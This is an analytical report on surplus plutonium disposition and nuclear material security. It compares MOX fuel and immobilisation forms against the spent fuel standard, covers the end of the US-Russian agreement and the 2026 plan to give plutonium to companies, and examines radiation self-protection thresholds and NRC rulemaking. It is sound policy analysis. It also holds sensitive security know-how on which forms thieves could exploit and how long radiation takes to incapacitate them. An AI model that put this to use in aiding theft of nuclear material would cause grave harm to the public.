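A MOX assembly for a light-water reactor has the same size and mass as an ordinary one. The main difference is that its fuel starts with much more plutonium. Spent MOX typically still contains 2 to 3 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the reference fuel. Thieves could therefore get the same amount of plutonium from fewer assemblies and would have less material to process.

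The panel rated MOX worse than the reference fuel on both of those barriers. It rated MOX better on detection during theft, because the younger and more heavily irradiated fuel would give off more heat and radiation, and better on hazards during processing. The MOX radiation field would be 1,000 to 1,500 rem per hour at one metre, about twice as strong as the reference fuel's, but the panel called the two "comparable" as barriers to thieves and so gave MOX no direct credit for the difference. The net difference from spent fuel was small, and light-water MOX complied with the standard.

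CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, use much smaller assemblies. Each is about half a metre long and weighs 24 kilograms, roughly a tenth as much as the lightest reference assembly. The burn-up is also much lower, at 9,700 megawatt-days per ton. The dose rate at ten years would be only about 50 rem per hour at one metre, which is below the usual threshold for self-protecting material. The panel rated spent CANDU MOX "much worse" than the reference fuel on item mass and worse on radiation hazard, detection during theft and hazards during processing. It did not rate it better on any criterion.

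The panel judged that this form did not comply. CISAC had concluded the opposite in 1995, stating that reactor options using either light-water or CANDU reactors could meet the standard. The panel's judgment seems better supported, because the panel had already allowed for the small amount of plutonium in each assembly by rating concentration as comparable, and nothing else compensated for the low mass and weak radiation.

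Ontario Hydro, which operated most of Canada's CANDU reactors, had proposed a possible remedy in 1995. Under this "CANFLEX" approach, workers would weld 40 slightly modified assemblies into a rack weighing about 1,000 kilograms. A higher burn-up of 25,000 megawatt-days per ton would help raise the dose rate to about 700 rem per hour. The intact rack would be as heavy and radioactive as ordinary spent fuel. However, the panel thought the rack might be enough easier to break up than fuel assemblies that someone seeking the plutonium would find it worthwhile, and it called compliance "marginal".

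This verdict is less secure than the other two. The panel rated the rack's plutonium concentration as comparable to the reference, but rated the rack worse on the quantity of material to process, which is closely related. CANFLEX fuel is 1.8 percent plutonium, so it might deserve "worse" on both. No one had worked on the concept since 1995, so the panel also had few design details to judge.

### Plutonium mixed into radioactive glass

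The first immobilisation plan was to add plutonium oxide directly to molten glass containing high-level waste, the highly radioactive residue of earlier weapons production. The glass would solidify into a log in which plutonium and fission products were mixed almost as closely as in spent fuel.

The log that CISAC accepted in 1995 weighed 2,200 kilograms and had about a third of the radiation barrier of a fuel assembly. Its glass contained 20 percent high-level waste and 1.3 percent weapons plutonium by weight. The assembly used for comparison came from a pressurised-water reactor, weighed 660 kilograms and had a burn-up of 40,000 megawatt-days per ton. The committee calculated the radiation at the surface of each object 30 years after discharge or production.

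The 1995 volume said that the log and the assembly contained about the same amount of plutonium. But at 1.3 percent plutonium, a log that size would contain between 20 and 30 kilograms, depending on how much of its mass is glass, while the panel's typical assembly contains only 6 kilograms. CISAC may have been thinking of a spent MOX assembly, which holds more. In either case, the log's plutonium concentration is low, and the panel later ranked concentration above item mass and radiation.

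The mixed glass proved hard to make. Dissolving enough plutonium required a different glass, processed at about 1,475 degrees Celsius. Caesium, the source of the radiation barrier, begins to evaporate above 1,200 degrees, so the heat would have driven it off. Changing the glass and the melter at the Savannah River site in South Carolina would also have delayed an existing programme to treat high-level waste there.

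### Can-in-canister

The Department of Energy avoided this problem by keeping the plutonium and the fission products apart. In its "can-in-canister" design, plutonium goes into small ceramic pucks. Workers seal the pucks in steel cans and mount the cans on a frame inside a large canister. The melter then fills the space around the cans with radioactive glass. The finished canister is three metres long, weighs about 2,500 kilograms and contains 28 to 29 kilograms of plutonium.

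This method kept the existing glass and let workers make the pucks in glove boxes instead of heavily shielded cells. The ceramic was also more durable than glass under repository conditions and easier for inspectors to measure. The canister as a whole was heavy, radioactive and dilute in plutonium, but the pucks inside, unlike spent fuel, were 10.5 percent plutonium and only weakly radioactive.

#### The supply of caesium

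The panel estimated a dose rate of about 500 rem per hour at one metre from a ten-year-old canister, comparable to the 500 to 800 rem per hour of the reference fuel. It made this rating conditional on an adequate supply of caesium. The process meant to extract caesium from Savannah River's liquid waste had failed, and a replacement was not expected before about 2010. One alternative under discussion would have left the caesium out of the glass.

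The estimate also seems optimistic about the amount. It assumed 33,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137 in each canister at filling. Gray and McKibben had calculated that 5,360 curies would give 100 rem per hour at one metre. About 79 percent of the caesium remains after ten years, so

33,000 × 0.79 / 5,360 × 100 ≈ 490 rem per hour,

which matches the panel's figure. But in 1998 Gray and McKibben expected only 12,000 to 18,000 curies per canister from Savannah River. By the same calculation, such canisters would give only about 180 to 270 rem per hour after ten years. Gray and McKibben thought that even adding the purified caesium stored at Hanford, another weapons site, could raise the dose rate at filling to only 500 or 600 rem per hour. The panel's assumption implies about 620.

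With the smaller supply, the canister's radiation barrier would have been roughly a third of the reference fuel's, much like that of the glass log CISAC accepted in 1995. But the panel warned that the barriers would no longer count as comparable if the canister's dose rate fell significantly below its estimate.

#### The dispute over the cans

A more serious concern was that someone might free the cans from the glass at the storage site and leave behind most of the mass and radiation. The Sandia red team had argued that knowledgeable attackers might do this quickly with an early version of the design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which led the design work, replied that this version might have been vulnerable but was obsolete, and that it considered the new one highly resistant. It also thought an attack violent enough to remove the glass would most probably make the plutonium impractical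 to collect.

Some members of the red team then briefly reviewed the new design. They found many changes consistent with high resistance, but they had done no detailed analysis or physical tests, and called for both before anyone placed much confidence in the result. The panel concluded that the canister could be anywhere from comparable to much worse than spent fuel on this barrier, and also recommended a programme of analysis and testing.

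Livermore's reply was partly reasonable, since a finding about one design does not automatically apply to the next. But the laboratory was defending its own product, and this barrier is one of those the panel weighted most heavily against theft. The designers had the burden of proof and could have met it only with tests.

Isotopic mixture was another weakness. The panel rated the canister "much worse" on it because immobilisation leaves the isotopes in weapons-grade plutonium unchanged. Gray and McKibben were more favourable. They expected the programme to blend plutonium from several sources, raising the share of plutonium-240 to between 9 and 12 percent, compared with about 6 percent in weapons-grade material and 24 percent in typical spent fuel. They thought the blend would fall outside the range a host country would want, though it would do little to stop a terrorist group.

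The panel judged that compliance depended on how well the canister resisted attack on site and on whether any processing of the pucks could be made easier to detect. It was fairly confident that additives could make processing easier to detect. If the canister did not meet the standard, the Department could put less plutonium in the ceramic, add caesium to it, or replace the pucks with smaller pellets spread through the glass. Each change would make the product more like the mixed glass that the Department had abandoned, with some of the same drawbacks.

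### Adding up the ratings

The next table gives the panel's ratings relative to typical spent fuel, where "better" means a higher barrier. For the rough check in the last row, better counts as +1, comparable as 0, worse as −1 and much worse as −2, and each score is multiplied by the barrier's sum in the first table.

| Barrier | Light-water MOX | Standard CANDU MOX | CANFLEX MOX | Can-in-canister |
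|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and bulk | Comparable | Much worse | Comparable | Better |
| Plutonium concentration | Worse | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable |
| Radiation hazard in taking | Comparable | Worse | Comparable | Comparable, given enough caesium |
| Reducing mass and radiation on site | Comparable | Comparable | Worse | Comparable to much worse |
| Detection of theft | Better | Worse | Comparable | Comparable |
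| Taking the item apart | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable | Better |
| Chemical processing | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable |
| Quantity to process | Worse | Comparable | Worse | Worse |
| Hazards in processing | Better | Worse | Comparable | Comparable |
| Detection of processing | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable | Worse to better |
| Isotopic mixture | Comparable | Comparable | Better | Much worse |
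| **Panel's verdict** | Complies | Does not comply | Marginal | Depends on further work |
| **Rough sum** | −2.5 | −25 | −8.5 | −8 if both open ratings prove comparable |

The panel spoke of "summing" only "in a manner of speaking", and a score like this is far too crude to replace its judgement. Still, it ranks the three MOX forms in the same order as the panel did. Even after successful tests, can-in-canister would have scored about as far from spent fuel as the CANFLEX rack, which the panel called marginal. Yet the panel was willing to call the canister compliant if those tests succeeded.

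Much of the canister's deficit comes from its rating for isotopic mixture. Blending might justify changing that rating from "much worse" to "worse", which would bring the total to −3, close to light-water MOX. With the original isotopic rating, the total would fall to −21 if tests showed that the cans were easy to remove, so the test results mattered more than the dispute over isotopes.

The favourable verdict on light-water MOX is also sensitive to the panel's choice of ratings. The panel rated two to four times the reference concentration as "worse". If it had chosen "much worse" for both concentration and quantity to process, the sum would have been −16. This shows how much latitude the word "roughly" gave the panel, not that MOX should have failed.

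The standard also came to apply to material outside the surplus. In *Spent DOE Nuclear Fuel* (2003), the National Research Council expected that the Department of Energy's own spent fuel, some 2,500 tons in more than 250 types, would have to be no more attractive to thieves than commercial fuel. Some types contained weapons material that was much easier to recover, so they needed stricter protection and did not necessarily meet the standard despite being spent fuel.

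### Dilution and burial

American policy later moved to a method that adds no radiation barrier. Under "dilute and dispose", workers mix plutonium with other material to lower its concentration, and the government buries the mixture in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). WIPP is a repository in deep salt beds in New Mexico for defence waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. In 1998 Gray and McKibben had expected only about 2 tons of the plutonium then in or near the surplus to go there as waste, in very dilute material.

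Under the panel's method, diluted plutonium as an item would fairly clearly rate much worse than spent fuel on radiation hazard, because nothing in the mixture replaces the fission products, and on isotopic mixture. Those two ratings alone contribute −20 to the rough sum, more than twice the deficit of the marginal CANFLEX rack. Theft would also be harder to detect because the mixture doesn't emit strong heat and radiation.

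Diluting the plutonium below its concentration in spent fuel could offset some of this. But 34 tons of plutonium would become 3,400 tons of material at spent fuel's concentration of 1 percent, and more than 10,000 tons at a third of a percent.

The case for the method therefore depends on burial, which the panel's rule excludes from consideration. Burial seems to protect well against theft once the repository is sealed. It does not protect the material during the earlier years of processing, transport and waiting, when the material would need security closer to that for separated plutonium than for spent fuel.

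Burial is also less convincing to other states, because the country that owns the repository controls access to it and the plutonium inside remains weapons-grade. Bunn warned in 1997 that Russia might see immobilisation in glass as a way of storing a reserve. Diluted plutonium without a radiation barrier would give Russia at least as much reason to object.

### The end of the US-Russian agreement

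The two governments had formalised their commitments in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, signed in Moscow on 29 August 2000 and in Washington on 1 September. After a 2010 amendment, it required each country to eliminate 34 tons of plutonium, according to *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. American officials estimated that the combined 68 tons was enough for about 17,000 weapons, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. That is 4 kilograms per weapon, the planning figure CISAC had used.

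Russia suspended its participation in the plutonium disposition agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions of the United States", and formally left nine years later. According to the translation in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the lower house of parliament adopted the law on 8 October 2025 and the upper house approved it on 22 October. President Putin signed it on 27 October.

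In May 1995 the United States and Russia publicly committed never to use in nuclear weapons any plutonium declared excess, and the Russian decree of 2016 repeated that promise for the material covered by the agreement. These promises remain, but they leave the plutonium itself unchanged, whereas disposition was supposed to alter it.

### Surplus plutonium as reactor fuel

In May 2025, a few months before Russia's withdrawal, President Trump ordered an end to dilute and dispose, except where the government had legal obligations to South Carolina, and called for a programme to use the plutonium as fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *Surplus plutonium for power reactor fuel* reported that in October the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for about 19.7 tons of plutonium in oxide and metal form.

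In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) confirmed that it had been negotiating over surplus plutonium since 27 May with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. IPFM's *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026) identifies the talks as part of the new Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program. The companies would pay for the processing plants and would have to submit plans for the plutonium's security, storage and disposition. The Department presented the change as turning an expensive liability into an energy asset. Oklo's chief executive described the plutonium as "bridge fuel" that could bring advanced reactors into operation sooner while other fuel supplies expanded.

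Critics' main concern was proliferation. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, quoted three Democratic members of Congress who argued that giving weapons-usable plutonium to private industry would increase the risk that other states or terrorists obtained it. They added that the United States could hardly discourage other countries from using plutonium for civil purposes while doing so itself.

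The plan also raises practical doubts because the United States has no reactors running on mixed-oxide fuel, as Kovac (2026) noted in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. In September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review of the plan on behalf of two watchdog groups and a local resident, according to a statement in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

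Reactor use could still produce a final form that meets the spent fuel standard, since the panel found that spent MOX fuel from light-water reactors does. But the panel was judging large assemblies that would have a substantial burn-up and remain as spent fuel. Gray and McKibben noted that spent fuel from fast-neutron reactors, one family of advanced designs, contains a much larger percentage of plutonium, and that this plutonium is closer to weapons-grade. Such fuel would do worse on plutonium concentration, one of the barriers the panel weighted most heavily, and probably on isotopic mixture.

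The Department also wants the programme to encourage recycling of nuclear fuel. If a company separated the plutonium from the fission products after irradiation to use it again, the material would lose its radiation barrier and no longer meet the standard. Until the plutonium has been through a reactor, it needs the protection that CISAC wanted for intact weapons, and it may now need that protection at several private plants.

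## When material counts as self-protecting

The 2000 panel treated radiation as one of eleven barriers and considered it only moderately important against theft. Regulators have long applied a simpler rule that lets owners guard nuclear material less heavily if it gives off enough radiation.

### One threshold in three versions

*Used Fuel Storage Security*, a paper by Durán, Garrett and Garrett from two American national laboratories, explains the two conditions in the NRC's rule. The material must be "not readily separable from other radioactive material", and its unshielded dose rate must be "in excess of 100 rems per hour at a distance of 3 feet" from any surface that someone can reach. The first condition prevents an operator from qualifying simply by storing plutonium next to something highly radioactive. Can-in-canister would have been hard to classify under that condition, because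 nearly all of its radiation came from the glass around the cans.

The Department of Energy's version comes from a 1995 guide and covers material that gives a dose of more than 100 rem per hour at one metre without shielding. It has no condition about separability, although the Department's manual on physical protection lists ease of separation among the factors its sites must consider. The IAEA's recommendations to governments include an equivalent figure of 1 gray per hour at one metre, also without shielding. They have included such a figure since 1975, as Dalnoki-Veress notes in *Improving RR Security* (2009), a conference presentation on research reactors.

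These versions are nearly interchangeable. The dose rates are equal for gamma rays, and 3 feet is 91 centimetres. An object that gives 100 rem per hour at 3 feet would give roughly 84 to 91 at one metre, depending on its shape, so the NRC's version is slightly easier to meet.

The NRC also uses the threshold to add requirements for shipments, not just to relax them, because it worries about sabotage of highly radioactive spent fuel as well as theft. Its physical protection rules apply to spent fuel shipments with a dose rate above 1 gray per hour at one metre, according to the May 2025 text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

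The regulators arrived at the same number in different ways. The U.S. number dates from 1969 and came from a draft health and safety standard on controlling entry to areas of very high radiation, according to *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (2009), an NRC staff policy paper for the agency's commissioners. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, considered simple scenarios of covert theft and concluded that radiation at this level would deter thieves. Dalnoki-Veress describes the IAEA's number as a psychological deterrent too.

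The Department of Energy started from a lethal dose instead. When it drew up its protection tables, specialists generally took 250 to 450 rem as the range in which half of those exposed would die. The Department used the midpoint and looked for a dose rate that would deliver it within three hours:

350 rem / 3 hours ≈ 117 rem per hour, rounded to 100.

The threshold depends as much on the choice of three hours as on the choice of dose. With a limit of 30 minutes, the same calculation would have given a threshold of 700 rem per hour.

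### What an operator can reduce

The NRC sorts "special nuclear material", the American legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, into three categories. Category I begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Owners of Category I material need a large, well-armed guard force, vaults and several layers of access control. Owners of Category III material need only basic measures, such as controlled access, detection and a response from outside the site, and don't need their own guard force.

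An ordinary spent fuel assembly can easily contain more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, enough to put it in Category I by quantity alone, but the NRC places it in Category III because of its radiation. Spent fuel has more protection than Category III requires, because the NRC also requires measures against sabotage. Sites with fuel in dry casks have physical barriers, surveillance, an on-site protective force and arrangements with the police. But Durán and colleagues report that the NRC does not consider commercial spent fuel an attractive target for theft in its "design basis threat", the description of attackers that operators must plan for. Because the fuel counts as self-protecting, operators have to plan for sabotage but not theft.

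Self-protecting status makes more difference at research reactors. Some American ones use highly enriched uranium in quantities that could require Category I protection. The NRC staff said in 2009 that all the licensed reactors of this kind normally kept their fuel at or above 100 rem per hour, and so needed only Category II protection.

The IAEA's recommendations also allow a state to lower the protection of irradiated fuel by one category. The Department of Energy made a larger reduction, placing commercial spent fuel in the lowest of its five attractiveness levels and the lowest of its four protection categories. It required only a locked area within a controlled property, while the NRC required a more heavily secured "protected area". Fuel with the same dose rate could therefore receive quite different levels of security, depending on who regulated the site.

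### Deterrence, later death and incapacitation

Radiation might prevent a theft by deterring people before they start or by disabling them before they finish. It can also kill them weeks later, but by then the theft may have succeeded. A threshold high enough for one of these effects may be far too low for another.

At 100 rem per hour, a lethal dose of 450 rem takes 4.5 hours to accumulate, and even a lethal dose would not by itself interrupt a theft. It could help protect the material only if the thief feared it or had to keep working with the material for a long time afterwards.

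Incapacitation requires much higher doses. Durán, Garrett and Garrett (2010), in their slides *Used Fuel Storage Security*, cite a finding that everyone exposed to 25 gray or more appears to become incapacitated within minutes. The NRC staff's 2009 paper used 5,000 to 10,000 rem, or 50 to 100 gray for gamma rays. At 1 gray per hour, even the lowest of these doses would take 25 hours to accumulate.

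The difference also matters for fuel well above the threshold. The National Academy of Sciences' lower bound for a fifteen-year-old assembly is 2,000 rad per hour at one metre. At that rate, a person would receive a lethal dose in under 14 minutes but would take 75 minutes to reach 25 gray.

Official documents have tended to blur the difference between radiation that incapacitates and radiation that deters. The NRC staff called 100 rem per hour the "incapacitation" threshold, and one paper's enclosure on spent fuel storage stated that anyone trying to reach material at that level would be incapacitated. By the staff's own figures, incapacitation would take at least 50 hours at 3 feet. Another enclosure to the same paper described the effect as deterrence, which is closer to the reasoning of 1969.

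### The Oak Ridge study

In 2005 Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a study of how radiation affects people's ability to carry out a task. Their main concern was spent fuel from research reactors. According to the abstract of a follow-up study from the same laboratory, *Characteristics and Dose Levels for Spent Reactor Fuels* (2007), research reactor assemblies are smaller and lighter than those from power reactors, give a lower dose and often contain more highly enriched uranium.

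The Oak Ridge group defined self-protection as incapacitation that prevents an exposed person from completing the intended task. Under this definition, it does not matter whether the person is afraid or later dies. Dalnoki-Veress summarises the method as a comparison between two times. One is the time *S* that an unharmed person would need for the task. The other is the amount of effective work that an exposed person can do before radiation disables them, which we can write as

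Σ ε(*t*) Δ*t* < *S*

Here ε is the person's efficiency, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the dose accumulates. The sum adds the efficiency over each short interval Δ*t*, so an hour at half efficiency counts as half an hour of work. If the total is less than *S*, the person cannot finish and the material is self-protecting for that task.

A cruder version shows how the dose rate enters. Suppose that people work normally until they have received 25 gray and then stop completely. At a dose rate of *D* gray per hour they can work for 25/*D* hours, so the material is self-protecting only if

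*D* > 25 / *S*.

If a person works at full speed until absorbing 25 gray and then stops, a dose rate of 1 gray per hour protects the material only against tasks that take more than 25 hours, while 100 gray per hour protects it against tasks that take more than 15 minutes. In practice, people would slow down before reaching 25 gray but might continue for some minutes afterwards.

The Oak Ridge group settled on about 100 gray per hour at one metre, a hundred times the regulatory threshold. Horowitz (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, reports that a person would be incapacitated in about 30 minutes at that rate. That is a total dose of 50 gray, the lower end of the NRC staff's range. Even at this rate, the group called the protection "limited". It concluded that, at the existing threshold, "self-protection from a committed terrorist does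 not exist" for research reactor fuel.

The definition seems right for deciding whether radiation can replace some of the guards. The figure of 100 gray per hour is less certain, because it depends on the task. In the crude formula, a task that takes twice as long needs only half the dose rate. But this uncertainty is too small to justify the old threshold, which would be high enough only for a task that took more than a day. A 1982 study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, cited by Dalnoki-Veress, also found that thieves could finish before radiation incapacitated them.

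### The proposal for 10 gray per hour

In 2009, the NRC staff wrote that it "could be reasonable" to raise the threshold tenfold, to 1,000 rem per hour (10 gray per hour) at 3 feet, which was still below Oak Ridge's figure. They did not ask the commissioners to make the change. That same year, Dalnoki-Veress independently used 10 gray per hour to calculate how long research reactor fuel would stay sufficiently radioactive, although he considered 100 gray per hour more appropriate for effective self-protection.

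The table shows how long someone at one metre would take to reach different doses. It includes a dose rate of 50 gray per hour, which the NRC staff proposed later.

| Dose rate at one metre | 4.5 gray (lethal to half within 30 days) | 25 gray (incapacitation, lower estimate) | 50 gray (incapacitation, higher estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gray per hour | 4.5 hours | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| 10 gray per hour | 27 minutes | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
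| 50 gray per hour | 5.4 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 100 gray per hour | 2.7 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

On these figures, 10 gray per hour looks far too low to incapacitate anyone in time. The staff answered that an adversary would probably be much closer than 3 feet. The dose rate is roughly inversely proportional to distance near a long object such as a fuel assembly, and to the square of distance near a small source. At 20 centimetres, it would therefore be about 5 to 25 times the rate at one metre. Material that gives 10 gray per hour at one metre would give 50 to 250 at 20 centimetres, enough to deliver 25 gray in 6 to 30 minutes.

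This makes the staff's suggestion more plausible, but only for someone who stays that close throughout. It makes the existing threshold little more plausible, because material at that threshold would still take between one and five hours to deliver 25 gray at 20 centimetres.

### Arguments for keeping a lower threshold

Radiation can deter a thief without incapacitating him. Most people would refuse to go near an object that could kill them, and a thief who steals for money presumably wants to survive. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on this reasoning in 1969, and Oak Ridge's result does not refute it, because the study did not measure deterrence.

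However, a threshold of 100 rem per hour best deters people who know that the material is radioactive but overestimate how quickly it would harm them. A thief who knew the dose rate would also know that half an hour beside the material gives far less than a lethal dose, and one who had never heard of the danger would not be deterred at all. At 1,000 rem per hour, a well-informed thief would have good reason to stay away, since a lethal dose takes less than half an hour. Deterrence may therefore also support a higher threshold, though not one as high as Oak Ridge's.

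Deterrence is also useless against people who accept serious harm or death. Durán and colleagues pointed out that the regulations predated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and needed to be reviewed for that reason. Nobody can say how many thieves would accept such harm. But heavy guard forces exist mainly to stop determined and capable attackers, so it is hard to justify reducing them because of a barrier that stops only less determined attackers.

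The practical objection to a higher threshold is that little material could meet it, or meet it for long. Dalnoki-Veress calculated that typical research reactor fuel, irradiated for more than four months, stays above 10 gray per hour for less than five months. Power reactor fuel remains highly radioactive for longer but falls below 100 gray per hour within its first decade, according to Durán and colleagues. A threshold at Oak Ridge's level would therefore almost eliminate self-protecting status. Some research reactors might then have to meet Category I requirements, and the NRC staff noted that the law directs the agency to let "widespread and diverse research and development" continue.

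Operators also could not easily solve the problem by keeping their fuel more radioactive. Dalnoki-Veress observed that safety specialists want the dose from fuel to be as low as possible, while self-protection requires it to be as high as possible. He proposed removing irradiated highly enriched fuel from research reactor sites within about five months, or sooner if possible.

If little material would meet a higher threshold, regulators have good reason to consider the cost of raising it and perhaps to phase it in, but that scarcity doesn't show that material below the threshold is safe. If only a few items are radioactive enough to stop a thief, the rest need other protection. A regulator that cannot afford to require that protection should say so openly rather than set the threshold low enough for most fuel to pass.

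A more persuasive argument for giving some credit to weaker radiation is that it makes stolen material easier to detect. The panel rated detectability above the radiation hazard, and detection works whether or not the thief is afraid. But it helps only if someone has the instruments to notice the radiation and the means to respond. Because detectability makes guards and alarms more effective without replacing them, it offers little support for a rule that reduces them.

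### From a fixed number to a test

The Department of Energy largely accepted the criticism. Bunn described its rules in 2014 in the Belfer Center's *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?*. Sites could reduce protection only if the radiation ensured "a high probability of failure of task(s) by an adversary". Bunn thought disabling thieves during the theft would require many tens of sieverts per hour.

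The Department's 2019 standard, as Horowitz explains it, still allows a site to move material to the lowest level of attractiveness because of its radiation. The site must first list the tasks an adversary would need to complete, estimate how long each would take, and determine whether the adversary could finish them all before becoming incapacitated. This procedure essentially applies Oak Ridge's definition.

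The IAEA has been more cautious, though it lets each state decide whether radiation justifies reducing protection. According to Bunn, its later recommendations suggest that states should "carefully consider" not making that reduction if the adversaries they plan for are willing to commit a malicious act.

A task-based test avoids the arbitrariness of a single threshold and can account for the difference between a light research reactor assembly and a heavy one from a power reactor. But its result depends on assumptions about the adversary that outsiders can rarely check, because such analyses are normally secret. A fixed dose rate is easier to inspect and enforce. It would also be defensible if the regulator derived it from a realistic task and an incapacitating dose, but nobody had done this for the figure of 100 rem per hour.

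### The NRC's attempts to revise the rule

The NRC staff's 2009 paper was mainly about how to categorise material, and the dose threshold was a side issue. The existing categories depended on the type and quantity of material, and hardly at all on its form. Five kilograms of highly enriched uranium fell into the same category whether it was a piece of metal or scattered through a railcar of contaminated soil. As a result, the agency had granted so many exemptions that the staff feared the exemptions would become unmanageable once new kinds of facilities applied for licences.

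The staff proposed also considering "material attractiveness," which would include the concentration of plutonium or uranium, how easily someone could separate it from other material, and how much more processing a weapon would require. The approach resembles the 2000 panel's.

It would also have made a higher dose threshold easier to introduce, because research reactor fuel that no longer counted as self-protecting might still stay out of Category I if its concentration of uranium was low. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, asked the NRC in August 2009 to consider the two questions together for much the same reason. Horowitz reports that the commissioners later approved a revised scheme of categories but left reprocessing plants for a separate, lower-priority rule.

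In April 2015 the NRC's Federal Register notice *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* announced a "regulatory basis", a document that sets out the grounds for a possible rule. According to Horowitz, the staff had concluded that the existing threshold probably did not provide enough security, because an adversary might finish a theft before the radiation incapacitated them. The staff proposed a threshold of 50 gray (5,000 rad) per hour at one metre. Material above that level would need no protection against theft, although rules against sabotage would still apply.

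This was five times the figure that the staff had called reasonable in 2009, and half of Oak Ridge's. As the table shows, it would deliver 25 gray in 30 minutes at one metre, with no need to assume that the adversary was closer. The proposed rule was therefore roughly equivalent to the Department of Energy's test, but it still used a number that inspectors could measure.

The staff would have partly offset this stricter treatment of radiation with more credit for dilution. A solid containing at least 1 but less than 10 percent plutonium would count as "moderately dilute". For a Category I quantity of such material, the operator would have to detect an attempted theft immediately and delay it long enough for the police to recover the material. For undiluted material, the operator would have to prevent its removal, with at least eight or ten armed tactical responders (the regulatory basis gives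 both numbers).

Bunn had criticised an earlier version of this idea, in which material containing up to 20 percent plutonium or highly enriched uranium could qualify. He argued that thieves could probably still carry away enough for a weapon. Any group that could build a weapon from pure plutonium would also have a good chance of extracting the plutonium from fresh fuel. The NRC itself had rejected blending as a basis for reducing protection in the 1970s.

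Bunn also gave an example of how much such schemes can differ. In 2002, 1,200 troops guarded 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium during its removal from a research institute in Serbia. International rules placed the material in Category I, but at a Department of Energy site it would have been in Category III and needed hardly any security.

His objection is convincing for fresh MOX fuel, which has almost no radiation barrier. It is weaker for spent fuel that has fallen below the dose threshold, because an outsider would still have to deal with a heavy object, remaining fission products and a lower concentration of plutonium. The 2000 panel considered concentration highly important against theft, so it would presumably have allowed some credit for dilution. But a general rule on dilution covers both kinds of fuel.

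The commissioners never formally approved the 2015 document. In August 2018 they approved a more limited rule, and in March 2019 the NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (2019) asked for comments on a revised regulatory basis. The rule's main purpose was now to write into the regulations certain requirements that the agency had imposed by order after the September 2001 attacks. By October 2019 the staff wanted to abandon the more limited rule as well. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Mulls Terminating Special Nuclear Material Security Rulemaking* (2019) quoted their conclusion that it was "not cost justified", because it would cost the agency and industry money without improving security.

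That judgement applied to the limited rule and is weak evidence about the value of a higher dose threshold. Facilities already had to follow the post-2001 orders, so writing the same requirements into regulations would have brought few benefits. A higher threshold could have changed how some material was protected.

In August 2021 the commissioners refused to end the work. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2021), the memorandum that recorded the decision, told the staff to return with "a full range of options" for the rule's scope and their effects on regulation, resources and timing. Morgan Lewis' *Commission Denies NRC Staff Request to Discontinue ISFSI Security Rulemaking* (2022), a law firm's note on a similar decision about spent fuel storage sites, attributed the refusal to the way the previous Commission had narrowed the rule through the budget process. The new majority wanted to reconsider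 the wider choices.

In September 2025, Horowitz wrote that the rule had never been finalised. He treated the threshold of 1 gray per hour as current and the 50 gray proposal as a possible source of ideas for future licences. The 1 gray threshold therefore appears to remain in force in 2026, more than half a century after it entered the regulations, and it is unclear whether the NRC will adopt the higher one.

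This could matter more if advanced reactor developers reprocess fuel at their own sites. The NRC ended its separate work on a reprocessing rule in 2021 because industry showed little interest, so such a plant would have no dedicated security rules. Horowitz expects the plutonium product's dose rate would probably fall below even the existing threshold. An operator who wanted lighter protection than Category I would then have to justify it by dilution, the approach Bunn opposed.

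## How the radiation barrier decays

Every assembly's dose rate eventually falls below whatever threshold a regulator chooses. Published estimates of when power reactor fuel falls below the existing threshold of 100 rem (1 sievert) per hour at one metre range from about 70 to 150 years after discharge. The range comes mainly from different assumptions about the initial radiation level, since analysts hardly disagree about how fast the radiation fades after the first few decades.

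### The sources of the dose at each age

Gamma rays supply nearly all of the dose from a 30-year-old MOX assembly, and neutrons contribute only about 0.1 percent, according to the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Dose Rate Calculations for Irradiated Assembly* (2023). The benchmark compared calculations from nine institutes in Europe and North America.

When fuel leaves the reactor, much of its radiation comes from fission products with half-lives of days or weeks, such as barium-140. Over the next few years, most of the dose comes from cerium-144, ruthenium-106 and caesium-134, which have half-lives of about nine months to two years.

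A small amount of a short-lived nuclide (a particular kind of nucleus) can emit more gamma energy than a large amount of a longer-lived one. Pergreffi, Padoani and Meloni (2019), who did the Italian agency ENEA's calculations for the benchmark, found that a uranium assembly contains about a tenth as much caesium-134 as caesium-137 at discharge. But caesium-134 decays about fifteen times as fast, and each decay releases nearly three times as much gamma energy. It therefore emits about four times as much gamma energy as caesium-137 at first, and the two become equal after four to five years. This fits the National Academies panel's view that caesium-137 dominates from about the fifth year.

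Two nuclides with intermediate half-lives matter for somewhat longer. Europium-154, a fission product, has a half-life of about nine years. Cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike traces of cobalt in the assembly's metal parts, has a half-life of 5.3 years.

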